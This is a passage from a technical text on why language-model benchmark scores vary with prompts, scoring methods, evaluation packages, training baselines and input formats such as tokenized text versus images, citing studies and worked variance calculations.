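An evaluator who can collect 100 answers per model does far better with ten items under ten prompts than with 100 items under one prompt. The last column shows how large a gap between two models must be for chance in the choice of prompts and items to rarely produce it. This gap is 1.96 times the square root of twice the error variance, where the error variance is the sum of all terms in the denominator except σ²(m).

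Psychometricians call the pilot that estimates the variances a G-study, and the calculation that compares possible designs a D-study. The advice depends on the pilot's results. If σ²(mi) were 12 and σ²(mp) were 2, one prompt and 100 items would give about 0.63. Adding prompts would still help, but the number of items would matter more than it does in the table. Truong and Koyejo present the same theory with human or machine graders in place of prompts.

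Anand's preprint *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the corresponding limit for benchmarks graded by a language model. With one judge, no matter how many items the benchmark has, the coefficient cannot exceed the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from the interaction between systems and judges.

A fault in the setup can also distort a G-study. Anand had each judge score each answer three times to separate random noise from the rest of the residual. At first, the software that relayed the requests returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. The fault was visible only in the identifiers attached to the responses.

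The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. If the evaluator in the example compares only models of similar strength, so that σ²(m) falls from 4 to 1, the coefficient for the design with ten prompts and 100 items drops from 0.76 to 0.45. The models differ less, while the prompts add as much noise as before. Anand found that the variance between systems shrank on three of four sets of questions when the comparison was restricted to ten current frontier models.

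### Prompts without a population

An evaluator can read Eρ² as a statement about prompts in general only by treating the tested prompts as a random sample, but there is no complete list of prompts to sample from. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three families of prompts as samples from a broader universe of commonly used strategies. One is a basic prompt, one asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one imitates systems that retrieve documents. These are distinct strategies that someone picked rather than drew at random, and three is very few for estimating a variance.

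Messing also treats prompts as random, because the benchmark's builders could have worded them differently. A language model wrote the variants by rephrasing one instruction, so they probably resemble one another more than prompts by different researchers would. Messing therefore calls the estimate a lower bound. The wording that Messing excluded on MMLU shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prompts. The formula doesn't determine which set to use.

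The formal assumption is that prompts are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the evaluator has no reason to expect one prompt to behave differently from another. A prompt that doesn't ask for an answer in the required form clearly violates this assumption. In Messing's simulations, unequal variability among prompts biased the projections by no more than 2%. This suggests that moderate differences between the prompts in a study cause little bias, but it is not evidence about kinds of prompt that the study never included.

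Anand's results for judges show how much the choice of judge population can change a coefficient. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the limit for a single judge was 0.600 with a panel of nine that included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current-generation judges, it was 0.798. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.8 took 25 judges from the wider population, or five from the narrower one.

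A similar objection applies to the models. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) has models from seven providers score the same material and treats the providers as a sample from a broader population of possible models. Messing instead treats models as fixed choices, because there is "no meaningful population to sample from". Models are also related to one another, because companies release several versions of one design and train on much of the same web text. Desai and colleagues allow for part of this by resampling whole model families when they calculate their margins of error, which leaves 31 independent units instead of 53. Anand's 42 systems are 14 models under three prompt configurations each, so they too provide less independent information than 42 separate models would.

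The variance between systems, σ²(m), is hard to estimate with so few independent models. In Anand's data, its uncertainty exceeded 100% of the estimate. The smallest detectable difference does not depend on σ²(m) and was uncertain by only about ±7%. Anand therefore recommends reporting the detectable difference first and giving Eρ² as a range.

Much of the method still applies if the evaluator makes no claim about prompts in general. A company whose product will always use one particular prompt needs to know how well each model works with that prompt. The system under test is then the model with that prompt, not the model alone, so σ²(mp) is now part of the signal. With the same invented variances and 100 items, the coefficient becomes (4 + 12) / (4 + 12 + 0.02 + 0.20), or about 0.99. The same 100 answers per model are excellent evidence about the models with this prompt, but they are still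 poor evidence about the models across prompts.

An evaluator who wants to generalise can first define a population. Wallach and colleagues say the purpose of the measurement should determine that population, so a study of ordinary users samples ordinary use and a study of attacks samples attacks. For a benchmark, an evaluator could collect the prompt templates in public code libraries and draw ten at random. The ten prompts would be a random sample, but only of those templates.

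Drawing prompts at random does not remove errors that all the prompts share. If every template asks for answers in a form that one model handles badly, averaging over ten templates gives a precise estimate of that model's ability that is too low. An average is also the wrong measure for many safety tests, because a model that writes working attack code under only one of ten ordinary prompts gets a low average even though it can write the code.

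## Experiments that vary the prompt, the answer format and the scoring

The prompt was the main source of error in the worked example of generalizability theory only because of the variances invented for that example. In experiments on real models, the prompt's effect varies widely. Changing the punctuation moves a score by tens of percentage points in some experiments, while a dozen differently worded prompts give almost the same score in others. The results differ partly because of how the experimenters marked the answers.

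### One character between the examples

The best-known result comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). They changed the formatting of few-shot prompts, which give a few solved examples before the question, without changing the meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 points between formats. The sensitivity remained in larger models, with more examples, and after instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests.

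The 76-point difference is the largest the paper reports, not a typical one. The paper also reports that how well a format works for one model only weakly predicts how well it works for another. This finding matters more for comparisons between models, because a format shared by all the models can still favour one of them.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates one example from the next, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could rank any of the models first by choosing the separator. A Llama model nearly nine times larger was no less sensitive to this choice. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its gap was 40 points, compared with 29.1 for the 8B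 model.

GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average over the 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an extreme case. Without it, the standard deviation would be below 6 points. A gap between best and worst depends heavily on the worst option, and it can grow but not shrink as experimenters try more options.

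Telling Qwen2.5-7B in the prompt which separator to expect between examples raised its MMLU score by 14.2 points. This suggests that the model had trouble recognising where one example ended and the next began. But some of the marks it lost without this instruction may have come from correct answers that the scoring program could not parse, and accuracy alone does not show how many.

### Crossing several choices

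A factorial design combines every option for one choice with every option for the others, so it can detect interactions between choices, which experiments that change one thing at a time cannot do.

Messing studied safety classification by having language models judge whether a chatbot's reply to a request was safe. The experiment used 141 such requests and replies as items, crossed five wordings of the judge's instructions with three temperatures and three judges, and repeated each combination eight times. The resulting 50,760 calls cost about $12. Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and prompt wording for about 4%.

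This experiment varied the wording of the judge's instructions, so the small prompt effect is weak evidence of how much a model under test would change its answers if someone reworded the questions. The percentages also depend on the statistical model. When Messing replaced a linear model with one designed for yes-or-no outcomes, the share attributed to disagreement between judges rose from 44% to 87%, although the order of the sources stayed the same.

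*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied the setup of the model under test. It used three open models of similar size (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) and five safety-related benchmarks. For each of the 15 pairs of model and benchmark, it crossed four prompt templates, three numbers of examples, up to three sampling settings and up to two scoring methods, giving 612 configurations in total. In one scoring method, the model writes an answer and a program extracts the label. The other, likelihood scoring, selects the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without generating any text.

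To measure how often rankings reverse, Li and colleagues take two models and count the setups in which each scores higher. The reversal rate is the smaller count divided by the number of setups. A rate of 0% means that the ranking never reverses, and 50%, the maximum, means that each model wins half the time. These are the rates for the least stable pair of models on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | What it tests | All setups | Written answers only | Likelihood scoring only |
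|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | n/a | 25.0% |

On TruthfulQA, how consistently one model beat another depended heavily on the scoring method. With likelihood scoring, the three models came in the same order in all 12 setups. With written answers, the less frequent winner in a pair of models still won in 13 of 36 setups. Across all 48 setups, the less frequent winner won in 23. These numbers fit together if they come from a single pair, with one model winning 23 of the written-answer setups and the other winning the remaining 13 plus all 12 with likelihood scoring. If so, changing the scoring method changes which model usually wins.

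On ToxiGen, rankings reverse under each scoring method alone, so mixing the two methods cannot fully explain the reversals. Unreadable answers do not explain them either. When Li and colleagues kept only setups where the program could read at least 95% of every model's answers, the highest rates barely changed on any benchmark.

The rate counts a lead of one question in 295 the same as a lead of 20 points, and models this similar in size can easily swap ranks by small margins. The order of a weak model and a strong one would probably reverse less often. Interactions were still large, accounting for 41% to 54% of the variance on the four benchmarks with written answers, so a uniform shift plus noise does not explain the results.

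Anyone who can choose the setup can exploit these reversals. On XSTest, all six orders of the three models appear in the grid. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who tries ten configurations and reports the best one gains an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale without any real improvement. Averaging over five prompts and three judges cuts that gain by 46%.

Evaluation setups with the same description can still differ. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally identical settings, and its scores varied by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages implemented the tests differently. For example, one compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D.

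*Beyond Benchmarks*, a factorial study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that evaluation choices alone changed accuracy by up to 70%. That figure covers the whole setup, including the output limit, so it shouldn't be quoted as the effect of the prompt. The study also generates new variants of the questions to examine the choice of items as another factor.

### When the best setup depends on the model's size

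Setup choices also affect what developers build. To choose training text for a large model, a developer may train a small model on each candidate collection and keep the collection whose model scores best. These small models are base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of collection depends on the evaluation setup, using 26 base models of 2 billion parameters and 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish.

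In one comparison, the rankings of six Norwegian models under two setups had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.6. If there were no ties, 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 came first under one setup and last under the other. The setups differ in five ways, including how they pose the question, adjust for answer length, and combine scores from different tasks, so the reversal alone doesn't show which difference caused it.

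To compare individual choices, Qian and colleagues matched setups that differed in only one respect. They had no correct ranking to check against, so they used three signs of a useful score: it rises as training continues, it is well above chance, and it ranks the models consistently from one stage of training to the next. They compared lettered multiple-choice questions with cloze questions, in which the model never sees the alternatives and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. They also compared counting correct answers with recording the probability of the correct answer.

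| Option | Comparisons won, 2-billion-parameter models | Comparisons won, three larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze question | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered multiple choice | 20% | 38% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

This is probably because small models have not yet learned how to answer multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, so a low score reflects unfamiliarity with the format as well as lack of knowledge. Accuracy also hides gradual learning. For example, it does not change if the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 30% while the probability of a wrong one stays at 40%. Both problems shrink as models improve, so a laboratory that keeps the same setup at every model size for consistency would be measuring a different mixture of skills at each size.

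Qian and colleagues call the comparison with larger models only suggestive, because it rests on three models with different training budgets. They also warn that a setup can satisfy all three criteria and still measure something narrow. At both sizes, using several prompts was better than using one.

### When the marking creates the sensitivity

A small example from PayPal shows how a prompt and a scoring rule can fail together. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) describe a system that reads about a planned product or policy change and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. They gave a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B the same cases under two prompts and marked the answers with the same program. Its accuracy was 0% under a generic prompt and 73% under the prompt used in the product, but there were only 11 cases, so 73% means eight correct answers.

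Under the generic prompt, the models that Khedar and colleagues tested recommended actions such as "delay_release" and "rollback", which are not on the list of five, and the program gave no credit for them. A person would probably accept "delay_release" as "delay", but "rollback" has no clear counterpart on the list. Some of the lost marks may therefore reflect good recommendations under the wrong name, but a more lenient marker could not confidently restore them all.

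On a larger set of 50 cases, Khedar and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 46% to 80%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 44% to 68%, and GPT-5.2 from 38% to 66%. The fine-tuned Qwen model rose less, from 62% to 78%. It was significantly ahead of all three without the paragraph but not with it, although 50 cases are too few to show that the models are equally good. Changing the scoring afterwards could not have given the models the definitions.

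Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make the strongest case that reports of prompt sensitivity are exaggerated. They argue that models often give equivalent answers in different words, and that rigid scoring records these differences in wording as differences in accuracy. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, varying the instructions, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer. They scored the results with the usual methods where these existed, then had a language model judge whether each written reply matched the correct answer.

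On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge marked its written replies, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. The last column is based on human marking of Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates.

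| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |

The columns that cover the same four models give the fairer comparison. Adding three commercial models makes the order look steadier, probably because they are much stronger than the open ones and rank above them under any template. On GPQA-Diamond the correlation for the four open models is only 0.50, so their ranking is still quite unstable after the change of scoring.

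The last column also shows sensitivity that isn't visible in average scores. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma-2 answered 24 of the 50 questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Averages can stay almost constant despite this, because the model gains some correct answers under a new wording and loses others. Some of the changes probably come from guessing on questions that Gemma-2 couldn't answer. This may not matter to a benchmark builder, but a user who asks a question once sees only the answer to that wording.

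Marking by program need not be rigid. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the rankings were about as stable under the program as under the judge (0.96 for both). Human markers also largely agreed with the judge.

On the multiple-choice tests, however, Hua and colleagues changed both what the model did and how the evaluator scored it. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the listed options, while the judge reads a reply that the model has written. Gemma-2's large swings may have come from asking a model trained to hold conversations for the probability of a bare label. If so, a strict program reading its written replies might have found much less variation.

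Their result also doesn't refute Su and colleagues, because rewording an instruction is different from changing the character that separates examples. It doesn't explain the reversals that Li and colleagues found among readable written answers, either. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a large prompt effect found with likelihood scoring or rigid matching should not count as instability in the model until someone has graded written replies by their meaning.

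### Training gains over a low baseline

The same problem has affected claims about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Researchers then report how much the benchmark score rose. If the original model scored badly because it did not follow the answer format, training can raise the score by teaching the format.

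Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something else. The uninformative rewards that worked for Qwen often failed to help models from other families.

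In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including this one. They compared the starting scores in the papers with scores for the same models in Qwen's own releases and in independent evaluations. Most of the starting scores were much too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the original model did under a better setup. The researchers suspected that the low scores came from the answer format, the parser, the temperature, the output limit and the lack of solved examples, all of which an evaluator can change without training the model.

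The size of the gain from random rewards depends heavily on the baseline. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% before training and 70.8% after, a gain of 21.4 points. Chandak and colleagues used a baseline of 64.3%, against which 70.8% would be a gain of 6.5 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that baseline from a standardised evaluation of the untrained model.

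| | Original setup | Standardised setup |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| After training with random rewards | 70.8% | Unknown |

The gain falls from 21.4 points to 6.5 when measured from 64.3%, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2. But this calculation compares scores from two different setups, and it assumes that the standardised setup would not help the trained model at all. If that setup added 14.9 points to both models, the trained one would reach 85.7% and the gain would still be 21.4 points. Training has probably already fixed some of the faults that a better setup would fix, so a smaller gain is more likely. Finding out how much smaller would require testing the trained model in the standardised setup.

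The same project later found more direct evidence that changing the prompt can produce much of the gain in score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that, with no training, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, close to the gain from training with random rewards. If capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, then a model that solves these problems with an irrelevant prompt already had the capability, and training made it appear without that prompt.

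According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training raised the share of solutions in which the model reasoned by writing program code from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose too. *Spurious Rewards* explains how random rewards could have this effect. The training method limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token at 10% can rise to about 12%. A token at 90% would have a ceiling of 108%, so the limit does not hold it back. Over many updates, this asymmetry can strengthen habits the model already has.

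Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination, which correcting the baseline does not remove. Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, proposes how uninformative rewards could help even without contamination. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, instead relate the conflicting results to how well a given model already suits the task.

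Trained and untrained models may also differ in how often they decline to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. A model that once left a question blank may then gain marks by guessing. The paper also warns against comparing a trained model with a baseline that was given less compute in the test.

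Chance makes small gains even harder to interpret. AIME 2024, a popular mathematics test, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the random seed, which affects the model's random choices of tokens, moved scores on the test by up to 15 points. They also found that running the same model on different computer clusters moved scores by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

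Under a standardised setup, reinforcement learning brought little or no significant gain to models that had already learned from the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Gains were larger for base models such as Qwen2.5-Math, although the trained models often still did worse than the instruction-tuned versions. The dispute has shown that many published gains are measured too poorly to tell how much of the improvement a better prompt would also have produced, but it has not shown that reinforcement learning fails to improve reasoning.

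### Designs that separate the prompt from the scoring

An evaluator can separate the two effects by saving the replies and marking them twice. Suppose a model answers the same questions under two prompts. A strict program marks all the replies, and then a careful person marks them again, with these invented results:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict program | 80 | 50 | 30 |
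| Careful person | 82 | 78 | 4 |

The program rejects correct answers worth 2 points under prompt 1 and 28 points under prompt 2, which accounts for 26 points of the apparent 30-point drop from prompt 1 to prompt 2. The remaining 4 points come from a difference in the answers themselves. The two effects can be separated because both markers score the same replies. Hua and colleagues make this kind of comparison on MATH.

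Likelihood scoring needs a further step because it produces no written reply to save. The evaluator can run every prompt in three ways: with likelihood scoring, with written replies marked by a strict program, and with the same replies marked for meaning. The difference between the first two results comes mainly from the change in what the model has to do, and the difference between the last two comes only from the scoring. Li and colleagues ran the first two, and Hua and colleagues ran the first and third for multiple-choice questions. Because each experiment left out one of the three, neither can show how much of the total difference between the first and third comes from the change in task and how much from the scoring.

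The evaluator should also compare results question by question and run each prompt more than once. If two prompts give different results on 20% of the questions, but two runs of the same prompt differ on 18%, very little of the difference comes from the wording. To check a training gain, the evaluator needs to test the model from before training and the model from after training under each setup. Doing so fills the empty cell in the table for random rewards.

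Crossing everything soon becomes expensive. Eight choices with two options each make 256 combinations for every model. *CAFE* (2026), a framework for factorial evaluations, names this cost as a limitation and proposes fractional designs, which run only a selected part of the grid. A half-size design for three choices could look like this:

| Run | Prompt | Answer format | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
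| 1 | A | Letters | Strict |
| 2 | A | Numbers | By meaning |
| 3 | B | Letters | By meaning |
| 4 | B | Numbers | Strict |

To estimate the effect of scoring, the evaluator compares runs 2 and 3 with runs 1 and 4. But if prompt A works best with letters and prompt B with numbers, this comparison will show a difference even when the scoring has no effect. The evaluator saves half the runs by assuming that such interactions are small. That assumption is doubtful for prompts and answer formats, given the 41% to 54% that Li and colleagues found. It is safer to use a fractional design to look for choices that seem to matter, and then to test every combination of those choices.

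To save money, it is often better to cut repeats than combinations. In Messing's safety data, using three prompts and three judges without repeats reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one prompt and one judge. The full grid, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much as the single setup and reduced the error by only another 3%.

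## Experiments that vary what the model can take in and put out

An evaluator can also change the channel, the route by which a task reaches a model or an answer leaves it, without rewording the question or re-marking the answer. For example, the same grid puzzle can reach a model as rows of digits or as a picture, and the model can answer with a full list of moves or with a short program that prints them. If a score falls when only the channel changes, the model may still be able to solve the problem but be losing marks in reading the question or writing out the answer.

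### How text and pictures reach the network

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes this method as learning pieces of words from their frequency. The algorithm starts with single characters, finds the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text and joins it into a new token. It repeats this, treating each joined pair as a single unit, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several.

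A tokenizer may split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The network receives three numbers, which don't show how the pieces are spelt. A person can count the r's by looking at the letters, but the network must have learned that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the number of r's in 7,790 words and found a significant failure rate.

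But the tokenizer preserves the information. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that a word's count is the sum of the counts for its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store every token's count and add up the counts for a given word.

Tokenization also seems to explain only some of the errors. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy at counting letters depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and more weakly on how the tokenizer split the word. In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), models could not meaningfully count letters in strings split into ordinary byte-pair tokens, but could when the strings were split in other ways. They still counted b more accurately than a, so better tokenization did not remove all of the difficulty.

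*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) asked models to count the items in a list. Random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as the comparison items, yet every model counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. In another test, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered "12" for 85% of lists with 11 items, and it also gave even answers for other lists with an odd number of items. It is hard to see how the input channel could cause a preference for even numbers.

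A picture goes through more steps. Software cuts it into patches, and a vision encoder, a network trained on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer then converts these lists into a form the language model can use alongside text tokens.

Details can disappear at the patch stage. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) analyses pictures of grids whose cells are filled with plain colours. If each patch is 14 pixels wide and each cell is exactly 28, every patch contains a single colour, so the model can find the grid lines only by comparing patches. The paper predicts that accuracy at counting the cells will drop at regular intervals as the grid changes size. But *Grid2Matrix* (2026) found that models read the contents of cells less accurately when the cells crossed more patch boundaries. A picture size that helps a model read the cells may therefore make it harder to count them.

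### How far the comparison with a sense organ holds

Tokenizers and vision encoders correspond to Russell's sense organs, but an evaluator can't easily swap them. The network learned to respond to one tokenizer's numbers, so a different tokenizer would give it meaningless input. The evaluator can instead change the size of the picture or leave it out.

If the evaluator shrinks a chart until its labels blur, the fault is in the setup. But when the evaluator sends a clear chart and the vision encoder loses the labels, the fault is in the model, because the encoder's weights also come from training. A low score may then underestimate how well the model reasons while accurately measuring how well it reads charts.

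How well a model reads an image also depends on what the image shows, more than the comparison suggests. Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, asked three models to copy fifteen 15-by-15 grids from images. Each grid was drawn once with text symbols and once with filled squares, and each model processed both versions with the same vision encoder. Claude Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 copied about 91% of the cells correctly from the symbols, and Gemini 3 Thinking copied 84%. With squares, all three scored between 60% and 73%.

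The drop is worse than those percentages suggest. Each grid was between 58% and 89% empty, so a model could reach a similar score by calling every cell empty. Levental also reports F1, which combines the share of filled cells that a model found with the share of cells it called filled that really were. F1 fell from about 84% for Claude and ChatGPT, and 63% for Gemini, to between 29% and 39%.

Levental concludes that these models locate things well in images only when those things look like text. Blurry image input would have hurt performance on both versions, so past training probably matters here as well as the quality of the input. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the squares had no grid lines, while the symbols marked both empty and filled cells and so showed where every cell was. People might also find the squares harder to copy.

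### The same puzzles as text and as images

Abstract puzzles are useful for comparing channels because they require little outside knowledge. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People see coloured squares, but nearly all tests of AI models present the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

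Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models both versions of ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks built around ideas such as "inside and outside". They also tested the models with and without Python, a programming language. These are the percentages of correct output grids at a medium level of reasoning effort:

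| | Text | Image | Text, with Python | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested | not tested |

The text scores alone would place o3 above people at abstract reasoning, while the image scores alone would place it far below them. Python helped o3 with images, probably because o3 could measure the picture with image-analysis software instead of relying on its vision encoder.

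Beger and colleagues tested whether the models had understood the puzzles by asking them to state the rule as well as draw the grid, then judging the rules by hand. With images and Python, Gemini stated the intended rule on 23.5% of tasks but produced the right grid on only 5.8%. For o3, the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%. Visual errors, such as getting the size of the grid wrong, affected between 49% and 77% of the tasks the researchers could assess, depending on the model. Grid accuracy therefore understates how often the models found the intended rule when the puzzles were given as images.

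Text can mislead in the other direction, by making a model seem to understand more than it does. About 27% of o3's correct grids in the text version came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. The models also used the order of the digits that stood for colours, although the colours themselves have no order. In a task about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two.

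Beger and colleagues then replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as "!" and "&". In two runs on ARC's public evaluation tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% and 80.8% with digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. They suspect that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the usual digits. The tokenizer may also split rows of symbols less neatly than rows of digits, but this preliminary test did not examine that.

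The output format also affected the results. People drew their grids with an editing tool, while models had to write rows of digits in a fixed layout. When the researchers accepted other layouts, Claude's text score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, although most other scores barely changed.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had already found this gap on ConceptARC, where GPT-4's image-reading version did substantially worse than the text-only version. Such puzzles can still be hard for models when presented as text. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used only text, and the best model solved all ten test grids on fewer than 24% of tasks.

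Adding a picture to the text can lower a model's score, even though the model loses no information. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved 10.2% of spatial puzzles from text alone and 2.8% from text and a picture together. In *ARCANA* (2026), adding images raised Gemini's accuracy on puzzles about an electric clock from 0% to 100% but lowered it on some other types of puzzle.

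*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with pictures, which lowered accuracy by 13.5 points for one picture and about 20 points for more than one. The longer input doesn't explain this loss, because accuracy stayed within a point of the text-only score when the researchers restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. Reasoning models lost less accuracy than others.

### Separating perception from reasoning

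A lower score on images does not by itself show that the model misread them. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the contribution of perception by splitting each task into two stages. First, a model described each image separately, so that it could not compare images to look for the rule. Then a model was given both the descriptions and the images and solved the task.

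They used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has small ARC-style grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver must say what one group of drawings has in common, and in ACRE, which objects make a board light up.

| Puzzles | Model | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, GPT-4o also wrote the descriptions for LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model. LLaVA's score rose to 82.5%, close to the 93.0% GPT-4o scored alone. Most of the gap between the two models on this test therefore came from how well each could extract information from the pictures.

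Wang and colleagues go too far in attributing the gains from two stages entirely to better perception. The prompts told the describing model to attend to objects, colours and shapes, and choosing what to describe is part of solving such a puzzle. Writing descriptions also gives the model more text to work with before it answers.

They also read through the failures and attributed roughly 80% of them to perception. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and perception comes first, so a task counts as a perception error if the model misread the grid, even if it would also have missed the rule. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC tasks, reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 when the model worked in two stages, so some of the misread puzzles were evidently too hard for it anyway.

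*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) uses a more direct control. It tests models on MATH-500 problems in three forms: the original text, a picture of that text, and text extracted from the picture. All the models did worse on pictures than on text. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model scores 90% on the original text, 87% on the extracted text and 75% on the pictures. Misread characters would account for about 3 points of the loss. The other 12 would be lost even though the text could be read off the pictures almost perfectly.

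This second loss may occur partly because models reason less when they receive a picture. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models given text as an image wrote much shorter replies and skipped the step-by-step calculation. Training models on images paired with the reasoning from the text version closed the gap without changing the vision encoder's design. The input channel can thus affect how a model reasons as well as what it perceives, so subtracting the image score from the text score does not isolate perception.

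### When a test requires a second skill

In psychology, an auxiliary task demand is an extra skill that a test requires. A child who understands a story may fail a test on it because she cannot yet hold a pencil. Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to AI in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

Suppose two models each find the right rule for 80% of grid puzzles, but one writes the grid in the required layout 95% of the time and the other only 50%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the models score 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% and 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. Their scores differ by 36 points even though they are equally good at finding the rule, the skill the test is named after.

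Such a demand probably contributed to the poor scores of the small Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish models on lettered multiple choice. Demands often lower weaker models' scores more, so progress can look sudden when a new model learns the lettered format.

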